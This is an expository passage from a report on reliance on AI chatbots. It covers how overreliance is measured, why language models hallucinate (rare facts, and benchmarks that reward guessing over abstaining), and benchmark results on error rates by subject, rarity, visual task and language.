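A reader can trust model answers too much overall, or can doubt them about the right amount but on the wrong topics. These failures are easy to confuse because both lead people to believe false answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that researchers usually count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, which doesn't show which failure caused the mistakes.

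They separate the two by comparing three scores on the same task:

- the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information to choose between the person's answer and the AI's on each question
- the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best occasions for it
- the score the real person achieved.

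The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is the gap between the two ideal scores. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following it on the wrong questions discrimination loss, which is the gap between the constrained ideal score and the real person's score.

They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. The method assumes that people have their own answer before they see the AI's, which is realistic for a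 reasoning test but less so for someone who asks a chatbot about savings limits because they don't know them.

Lee and See make a related distinction for machines in general in *Trust in automation* (2004). Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Trust has low functional specificity when it reflects the machine as a whole and doesn't vary with how well the machine performs each function. For example, a reader's trust in a chatbot has low functional specificity if it is the same for vaccines, tax and cooking.

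The two failures need different remedies. In the worked example, 200 additional random checks among the answers the reader hadn't yet checked would find 16 more errors, but would double the effort. Moving the existing 200 checks to the unsuspected topics would find 8 more. A general warning could encourage more checking, but readers still wouldn't know where to look. The evidence for such warnings is also discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues cite one study in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how people used its diagnostic advice, and another in which measures aimed at the source made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

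### Stakes and the cost of checking

An error count gives a wrong film title the same weight as a wrong medicine dose. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Laplace applied the same idea to criminal trials, measuring the danger of acquitting someone as the probability of the offence multiplied by its gravity.

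The expected loss from leaving an answer unchecked is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm from acting on it if it is. Suppose a chatbot gets children's paracetamol doses wrong 2% of the time and a mistake does harm equivalent to £5,000. The expected loss is £100. If it gets actors' birthdays wrong 20% of the time and a mistake does £1 of harm, the expected loss is 20p. If checking either answer takes £1 worth of the reader's time, the reader should check the dose but not the birthday, even though the birthday is ten times as likely to be wrong.

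Extra care with medical answers can therefore be sensible even if they are wrong no more often than other answers. Checking by motive can also be worthwhile if mistakes on suspected topics do more harm. In the worked example, errors are twice as common on the unsuspected topics, so checking by motive prevents as much harm as random checking if a mistake on a suspected topic is twice as harmful. If it is three times as harmful, checking by motive prevents more harm than random checking, even though it finds fewer errors. But checking by motive can also miss the more harmful mistakes, because they can occur on mundane questions like the paracetamol one.

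Some people already check this way. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes. Some said they checked when the subject was important or when a mistake would embarrass them at work, and others said they didn't bother with unimportant tasks. People were describing their own habits, and may have flattered themselves. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this could fail when the errors are hard to spot.

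A reader usually knows much more about the stakes than about a chatbot's error rate on a given topic. If the error rates are unknown or roughly equal, it makes sense to choose which answers to check based on the stakes.

The effort of checking also matters. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that this effort may limit the use of AI more than how often it makes errors. Checking a figure that a tool has copied from a document takes much less effort than finding it, whereas checking a judgment can take nearly as long as making it. Similarly, a private reader can find the ISA limit on a government page with one search, but may have to read several conflicting studies to learn whether a supplement protects the heart. If a contested answer takes ten minutes to check and a mundane one takes two, the time needed to check 200 contested answers would be more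 than enough to check all 800 mundane ones. In the worked example, checking the mundane answers instead would find 64 errors rather than 8.

### What researchers would have to measure

Whether the incentive heuristic misdirects readers, and how much harm this does, depends on these quantities:

- **Error rates by motive.** How often models are wrong on topics where somebody gains from a falsehood and on topics where nobody does, with similar difficulty and documentation in both groups. The same rates for web sources would show whether the heuristic works better there.
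- **The mix of questions.** What share of people's real questions falls into each group. If almost all of them are mundane, even a low error rate there could account for most of the errors people meet.
- **Doubt and checking by topic.** How much people trust answers in each group and how often they check them, in experiments that vary motive and stakes separately.
- **The success of checks.** How often a check exposes a wrong answer, and how often it leads someone to reject a right one.
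- **Costs.** What people lose by acting on a wrong answer in each group, and how long a check takes.

Researchers would need to sort the topics by the motives that readers see, since many readers won't know about the paid tax refund firms. They would also need large tests, because errors are fairly rare. A test needs about 550 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

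## Why language models make errors without a motive

Language models would make false statements even if every sentence they learned from were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no rule, and their proof gives an estimate of how often it should happen. Rare facts are only one cause of error. Models also guess because the usual tests reward guessing, and they can make mistakes even when given good information.

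### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow from a rule, so a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala's proof is about arbitrary facts, which don't follow from a rule, such as what someone called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help anyone work out the next.

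Suppose a model's training text mentions birthdays 100 million times and always gets them right. Of these mentions, 80 million are about 5 million well-known people, who come up 16 times each. The other 20 million are about people who come up only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the share of mentions that are about someone who comes up only once, so here it is 20%. (These people make up 80% of all the people in the text, but the rate counts mentions.)

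The singleton rate estimates how much the training text is missing. If someone removed one of the 100 million mentions at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest contained nothing about that person's birthday. A new mention from the same kind of text is much like the removed one, so there is also about a 20% chance that it concerns a person whose birthday does not appear in the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

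Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. They call a language model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often, on average. This is different from the match between a reader's confidence and accuracy. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would never be wrong, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because those birthdays make up 80% of mentions in real text and would make up 100% of the model's. A calibrated model has to state birthdays it has never seen in the other 20% of its mentions. Each person has 365 possible dates and the model has no basis for choosing between them, so nearly all of these statements are false.

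Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the proof to cover users' questions and training examples in which the reply is "I don't know". They showed that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the second and third terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 1,000 mentions, the third term would be more than 100% and the result would guarantee nothing.

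Examples of "I don't know" in the training text don't solve the problem, because a model that declined more often than its training text did would no longer be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the lower limit on errors can't be raised much. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, derives more lower limits of this kind.

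These results apply to models that have only been pre-trained, but the public uses models that have also been post-trained. Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination isn't inevitable. GPT-4, for example, hallucinated less after post-training and also became less calibrated, as their argument predicts. A chatbot that says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned someone's birthday can avoid the limit.

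The singleton rate does not explain every invented fact either. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting made-up cases. But the title of an article should usually appear many times in the training text, because authors list their articles on their own web pages and other people cite them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title accurately along with everything else it has to learn.

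### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues put both kinds of error into one framework by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones that somebody chose at random. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If E false statements are possible, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

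error rate in producing text ≥ 2 × error rate in judging statements − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. In the birthday example, the model spreads its probability so thinly over the birthdays it hasn't seen that it rejects all the true ones. These are 20% of the true statements and therefore 10% of the whole test. Doubling 10% gives 20%, the same as the singleton rate. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has no way to leave the false ones out.

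Researchers have studied for decades why programs misclassify things, and the inequality means their explanations also apply to text. A program may lack the data, as with birthdays, or its design may be wrong for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because it uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Modern models rarely misspell words because they represent spelling patterns well.

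### When guessing pays

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude offered an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Post-training could have taught these models to decline such questions, but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers use to compare models.

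Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and declining scores none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining if the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday.

If a wrong answer instead loses L points, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × L. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

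| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with a 30% chance | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A small penalty for wrong answers does little to discourage guessing. A zoology lecturer who commented on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten takes off 0.3 points for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold for guessing 23%. On a question with four options and one right answer, a student who knows nothing should still guess, because a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

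Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead the grader to score an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

They also ran an experiment to show how this scoring discourages developers from reducing errors. Each of four leading models answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then declined to answer whenever its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lost some right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the change. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

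The arithmetic is sound, and the experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful change, but neither shows how much of today's hallucination comes from developers optimising for such scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect do this throughout a model's development, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-5-mini looks better than the older o4-mini when wrong answers are penalised. A reader who judges sources by their incentives might therefore want to check the argument, and can do so from the formulas.

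### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some human exams do. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. The four models they tested declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

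Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of four small open models. Moon instructed each model to answer only if its chance of being right was above a set threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on how often they declined. Without it, they declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, which is the opposite of what the rule requires.

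A model could fail this way because it has no good estimate of its chances of being right. To test this, Moon told the models the probability that a particular answer was right, but their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Training one of the models on the rule didn't make it reliable either. At the 75% threshold, the trained model answered about 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%.

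Small open models may be worse at this than the largest commercial ones, and Moon's results cover instructions and light retraining, so they don't show what developers could achieve by building penalties into all of post-training. The results are still a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. A chatbot that often says "I don't know" may be responding to the wording of its instructions, in which case its remaining answers could be less reliable than its abstentions suggest.

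### Errors that a lookup may not cure

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, because a fact that appeared once in the training text may still be easy to find online. It helps less with other causes of error, and it introduces new ones.

| Cause | Example | What retrieval does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare fact | A birthday from a single obituary | Fixes the error if the search finds the page |
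| Outdated information | Last year's savings limit | Usually helps, but the search may return an old page |
| Rule that differs by place | The size of a pint | Helps only if the search is about the right country |
| Misread source | A fee from the wrong row of a table | Supplies the right page, which the model may still misread |
| Satire taken literally | Bees that power computers | Can introduce the error |
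| Slip in counting or seeing | An 8 in a photograph read as a 3 | Rarely helps |

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that pre-training data stop at a fixed date and contain information that was already old by then. Models are usually reliable on facts that appear often in their training data, but outdated facts are an exception. If a government changes a savings limit that has stood for years, thousands of old pages will still give the previous figure and only a few will give the new one, so a model that has learned the most common answer will be wrong.

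An answer can also be correct in one country and wrong in another. A British pint is 568 millilitres and an American one is 473. If a reader in London asks how many millilitres of milk are in a pint, without mentioning the country, and gets the American figure, they will use about a sixth too little. Kalai and colleagues left such cases out of their 2025 analysis. Their example was a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. No one can detect such an error from the question and answer alone. Looking up "pint" won't help unless the model also finds out where the reader lives, which it could do by asking.

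Models sometimes add facts that aren't in a document, even when told to use only that document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this has to happen, because a program could compare the answer with the document and remove anything the document doesn't support. They also note that OpenAI had reduced these errors more than it had reduced errors about the world in general. Misreading a source is therefore easier to fix than not having one. But readers may find it harder to notice, because the answer comes with a link to a genuine page.

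A language model can mistake satire for fact when it misjudges a source. A search can return a page like the April Fool's story about bees without showing that it is a joke. A human reader might notice the date or the name of the website, but a model working from a short extract may not have either.

Counting errors arise because models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often longer than a letter. DeepSeek-V3, for example, might receive the word "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling out the word solved the problem, and a search engine would have been little use. Models that accept photographs can similarly misread a digit on a meter or a medicine label, and no web page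 will contain the right reading.

Retrieval can improve accuracy even when it adds no new information. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model could consult a database of facts taken entirely from its own training text. This could help because the database stores titles exactly, which the model may not do. But a search may find nothing, and the usual scoring still rewards a guess when that happens. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper says that some questions have no answer that any search could find.

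### Why these errors do not depend on who gains

The limits on error rates depend on how often a fact appears in the training data, how many wrong answers are possible and how well calibrated the model is, not on whether anyone would profit from a wrong answer. A birthday mentioned only once, in an obituary, is hard to learn whether or not somebody wants to hide the person's age. Likewise, a model misreads a table because of how the table looks, and it gives the size of an American pint because the reader didn't mention a country.

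Motive can still correlate with error rates indirectly, because it affects how much people write about a subject. Kalai and Vempala observe that the purpose of publishing an article is to advertise it, so they expect references to appear many times. Similarly, a company will repeat its product's name on thousands of pages, while nobody has much reason to repeat the minutes of a town meeting. Models should therefore make fewer errors from this particular cause on facts that somebody wants to spread.

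Falsehoods that a model copies from its training text are the main exception, but Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can look for well-known falsehoods and train models not to repeat them. They are much less likely to do this for an old library timetable that nobody has complained about. The theory does not cover how many copied falsehoods remain, so researchers would have to measure how far this training protects contested topics.

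### Whether a reward for guessing is a motive

The obvious objection is that these errors do have an incentive behind them. According to the title of the 2026 paper, accuracy tests "incentivize" hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues call it an incentive problem. If developers reward models for guessing, a reader seems right to ask about incentives.

But the reward is for answering and doesn't favour any particular falsehood. A vitamin seller is like the witness in Laplace's urn example who has bet on 79, whereas a model taking an ordinary test is like a witness who didn't see the number and names one anyway in case it is right.

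Developers do gain when their models answer confidently. High test scores attract customers, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that an AI that told everyone "IDK" wouldn't be worth the electricity. This is a reason to trust chatbots less in general, but it doesn't help people decide which topics to trust them on, because a right answer about a savings limit earns the same point on a test as a right answer about a vaccine. Rewards based on users' approval are different because they depend on whether users like the answer's content.

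Philosophers and bloggers have argued about how to describe a source with this kind of incentive. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted by Language Log, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what they are trying to do. Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit as speech or text produced without concern for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, and Humphries says this intention is the difference between the two. The paper argues that ChatGPT's output, whether true or false, is at least soft bullshit.

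Alexander's account of bounded distrust dealt with which falsehoods to expect from a source. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares models to students taking an exam. He recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests but never writing "John Smith" when he didn't know a name, although it would occasionally have been right. Embarrassment stops people from making such guesses, but models don't feel it. Alexander originally wanted to call hallucinations lies, because researchers have found that features related to deception become active in a model when it hallucinates. Friends persuaded him that this was wrong, since the model has no better answer to hide.

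Contrary to Alexander's account, pre-training does penalize wrong guesses, as one of his commenters pointed out. The less probability a model gave to the word that came next, the larger the penalty. If the model doesn't know someone's birthday, its best strategy is to spread probability over all 365 dates. The false statement appears only when a chatbot has to print one of them. Alexander's comparison with exams works much better for the later tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

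The two descriptions seem to predict different things. If a model had no information about how likely it was to be right, the questions it declined would be no harder for it than the ones it answered. In Kalai and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini with no special instructions declined 63% of the factual questions and was right on about 43% of those it answered. When told to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything, and its wrong answers rose from 21% of all questions to 77%. If its original answers stayed about as accurate, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so it must have had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

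Hicks and colleagues could accept this result, because having information about the truth is different from caring about it. A student can suspect that an answer is wrong and write it down anyway. The disagreement is partly about whether a program can care about anything, which abstention rates can't settle. But the word "guess" is more useful to a reader because it suggests that some answers deserve more doubt than others.

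In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the pseudonymous philosopher Hilarius Bookbinder rejects the term "bullshit" for a different reason. Bookbinder made up the phrase "13 monkeys in a blender" and asked the chatbot Grok about it. Grok explained it as a little-known idiom and cited a Reddit post that Bookbinder couldn't find. Bookbinder argues that this answer was too orderly to be bullshit and was more like the confabulation of people with severe amnesia, who sincerely invent memories to fill the gaps. This objection treats bullshit as more or less random, which Hicks and colleagues' definition doesn't require. But "confabulation" still describes well how smoothly the false details fit with the true ones.

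If hallucinations are guesses, a reader can look for signs that a model had to guess. One sign is disagreement between models, as when three chatbots gave three different meanings for PGGB. Another is that the fact probably appears on very few pages, like the opening hours of a village library or the date of a local election in 1974. These signs concern competence, so a reader who looks only for a reason to lie will miss them. They also won't reveal every error, because some wrong answers, such as the American pint or last year's savings limit, appear on thousands of pages.

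## How error rates vary with subject, rarity and kind of task

If models guess when they have little to go on, they should make most of their errors about things that few people have written about. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 15 models to write a paragraph about each of 7,919 people, places, products and other named things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. A program then split each paragraph into claims and looked for support for each one in the top ten Google results. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, made about 27 claims per paragraph, and the program found support for 92% of them.

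Zhao and colleagues published separate results for the five largest categories. This table shows the share of claims without support.

| Category | Average of the 15 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Finance | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Culture and entertainment | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Geography | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Computing | 10% | 6% | 6% |

People and finance were the hardest categories on average, but Claude 3 Haiku did as well on people as on computing. It declined to describe 27% of the names on the list, probably including many of the obscure people. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models described, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o. So the apparent difficulty of a subject depends partly on how often a model abstains.

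Rarity had a more consistent effect. 52% of the names had no Wikipedia page, and all eight models in a closer comparison were less likely to write a fully correct paragraph about those names. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how rare each name was from the probability that another language model gave it. Models without web search did much worse on the rarest names, while the decline was smaller for models with web search.

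The checking program makes the Wikipedia result less certain. Zhao and colleagues reviewed claims that it had marked as unsupported and found that 19–26% were not mistakes. Often the program had failed to find the right passage. This presumably happens more often when few pages mention the subject, so some of the extra "errors" on obscure names may be true statements. The program also gave credit for trivial claims, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university, which makes all the models look more accurate than they were.

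### What went wrong in real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined people's real conversations with language models, whereas WildHallucinations used names from such conversations but not the questions people asked. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 800 exchanges from 400 English conversations held between April and August 2023. Human annotators found errors in 31.4% of the replies. The rate was 60% both for number problems and for dates and calendars, 36% for health, 28% for finance, 18% for cooking, and zero for philosophy, definitions and legal concepts.

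These figures have several problems as a guide to what to check. One is that the groups are small. Ren and colleagues divided 400 conversations into 24 topics, which leaves an average of about 33 exchanges per topic. If 12 replies out of 33 contain errors, the rate is 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 53%. With samples of that size, we can't tell whether the error rate was higher for health than for finance.

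The zero error rate for philosophy and law is even less informative. A program grouped the conversations by their opening questions, and GPT-4o named each group from a list of its most common words. The words for the philosophy and law group included "meaning", "life", "universe", "twins" and "offense", which doesn't sound like a fair sample of legal questions. The other five topics with no errors were mostly greetings, jokes and equipment tests, where a chatbot states few facts.

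Ren and colleagues also count a reply as a hallucination if it conflicts with what the user asked. In one of their examples, someone asks how to make amphetamines and the model instead describes what amphetamines are, perhaps accurately. About a third of the errors they found were of this kind, and some of those contained no false statements.

AuthenHallu's annotators agreed only moderately about which replies contained errors. They scored 0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and one annotator judged the second half of the conversations alone. The models were also weak, even for 2023. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote 46% of the replies, and GPT-4 wrote about 1%. AuthenHallu is good evidence that errors were common in ordinary use and that those models had particular trouble with dates and arithmetic, but it doesn't show which subjects are risky now.

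### Recalling facts and admitting ignorance

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how well current models recall facts without a web search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The company tells each model that it is better to admit it doesn't know than to give a wrong answer.

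The test produces two measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate if it answers many questions correctly and guesses at the rest. Jackson and colleagues combine the two in an index: the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

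The last column of this table estimates what share of the answers a model gives are wrong, which neither measure shows. The estimate is based on the published scores and leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | About 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | About 58% |
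| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | About 69% | About 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | About 59% | 11% | About 7% |

In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it declined most of the questions. It was usually wrong on the ones it did answer, and a reader who got an answer from either model had a similar chance of being misled. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, but a model can reach that figure by declining almost everything.

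The October 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new version. These are harder, so comparing the figures with those from 2025 understates how much models have improved. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but was a much safer source, because it declined to answer most of the questions it would have got wrong.

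The results by domain are useful mainly for comparing models within a subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. For the newest models, Artificial Analysis shows each domain as a row of colours from red for the worst model to green for the best. The chart can help a hospital choose a model, but because the company scales the colours separately for each domain, it doesn't show whether models make more errors about health than about law.

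Raw scores wouldn't answer that question either, because the company chose difficult questions in every domain. A low score in law might only mean that it had found harder law questions. The test also uses only English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Since GPT-5 wrote the questions, their wording may suit OpenAI's models.

### Easy tasks that models fail

People also ask chatbots to count things, read signs and follow instructions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks like these that most people can do in about a minute. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts consist of 136 originals and three close variants of each.

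Every model answered every prompt six times, without web search or other tools. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also worked out how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On this measure, the five best averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

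Much of the fall is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. Asking again might expose an error on a prompt the model sometimes gets right, but not on one it fails every time.

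Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues found that 40% of the failures they sampled were nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model from a different company assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

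Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on visual tasks than on mathematical and symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues cut the model's reasoning from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual tasks.

People found almost the opposite tasks difficult. On the original prompts, they were most accurate on visual tasks (84%) and less accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models averaged 83% on visual tasks and 98% on mathematical and symbolic ones. People answered a larger set of prompts than the models did, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. Even so, someone who checks only the tasks that seem hard would check the logic puzzle and trust the count of the mugs.

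The result for mathematical tasks is also very different from the 60% error rate AuthenHallu reported on number problems in 2023. The questions weren't the same, but the change is far too large for that to explain all of it. It may have been reasonable to worry about dates and sums in 2023, but a reader who still treats them as the main danger will miss more of the errors that current models make.

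These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed. They kept an original prompt only if at least three out of four people got it right and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule about model failures to the variants. Error rates on ordinary easy requests are probably much lower. Pictures accompanied 58% of the prompts, which is surely far more than in everyday use, so the share of errors that involve pictures could also be quite different from 73%.

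The selection matters a little less than it might, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. Newer models seem to share some weaknesses with older ones. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. A model's failure on one version only weakly predicted its failure on a similar one. So a reader who knows that models are bad at counting objects still can't predict which pictures they will miscount.

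### The day's news in six languages

When a model doesn't know something, the usual remedy is to let it search the web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well this works for news no more than about a day old. For 14 days in February 2026, they used a model to write multiple-choice questions from articles by six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%.

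Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives an average accuracy of 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. With GPT-4o mini excluded, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5–8% in the other languages.

The models could read Hindi well, but their searches often didn't find the Hindi article. They then tended to answer from an English page on the same broad subject. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the usual figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. English Wikipedia was that chatbot's most common source when it answered Hindi questions.

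In the audit, Suzgun and colleagues marked an answer right if it matched the BBC article, so the industry site's figure in this example counted as wrong even though it might have been just as good. They attributed 33% of all errors to this kind of substitution and another 39% to failing to find any relevant material. When a chatbot found the right page, it nearly always gave the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues got very different results in 2024. Of 119 unsupported claims by two models with web search, they attributed only 4% to the search and 44% to the model's failure to follow a page it had found. Better models probably explain some of the difference. The searches were also easier in 2024, because a search for the name of a camera or a university brings up many suitable pages, while the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur that morning may appear on only one or two.

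When Suzgun and colleagues turned off the search, the models' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would score 20%. The models were trained before the events happened, so they must have scored above that by inferring which option was most plausible.

The wording of a question mattered at least as much as its language. On four days, the researchers changed one detail in the English questions so that the questions assumed something false, like the £25,000 ISA allowance in the Which? test. Accuracy among the four leading chatbots in this part of the audit fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

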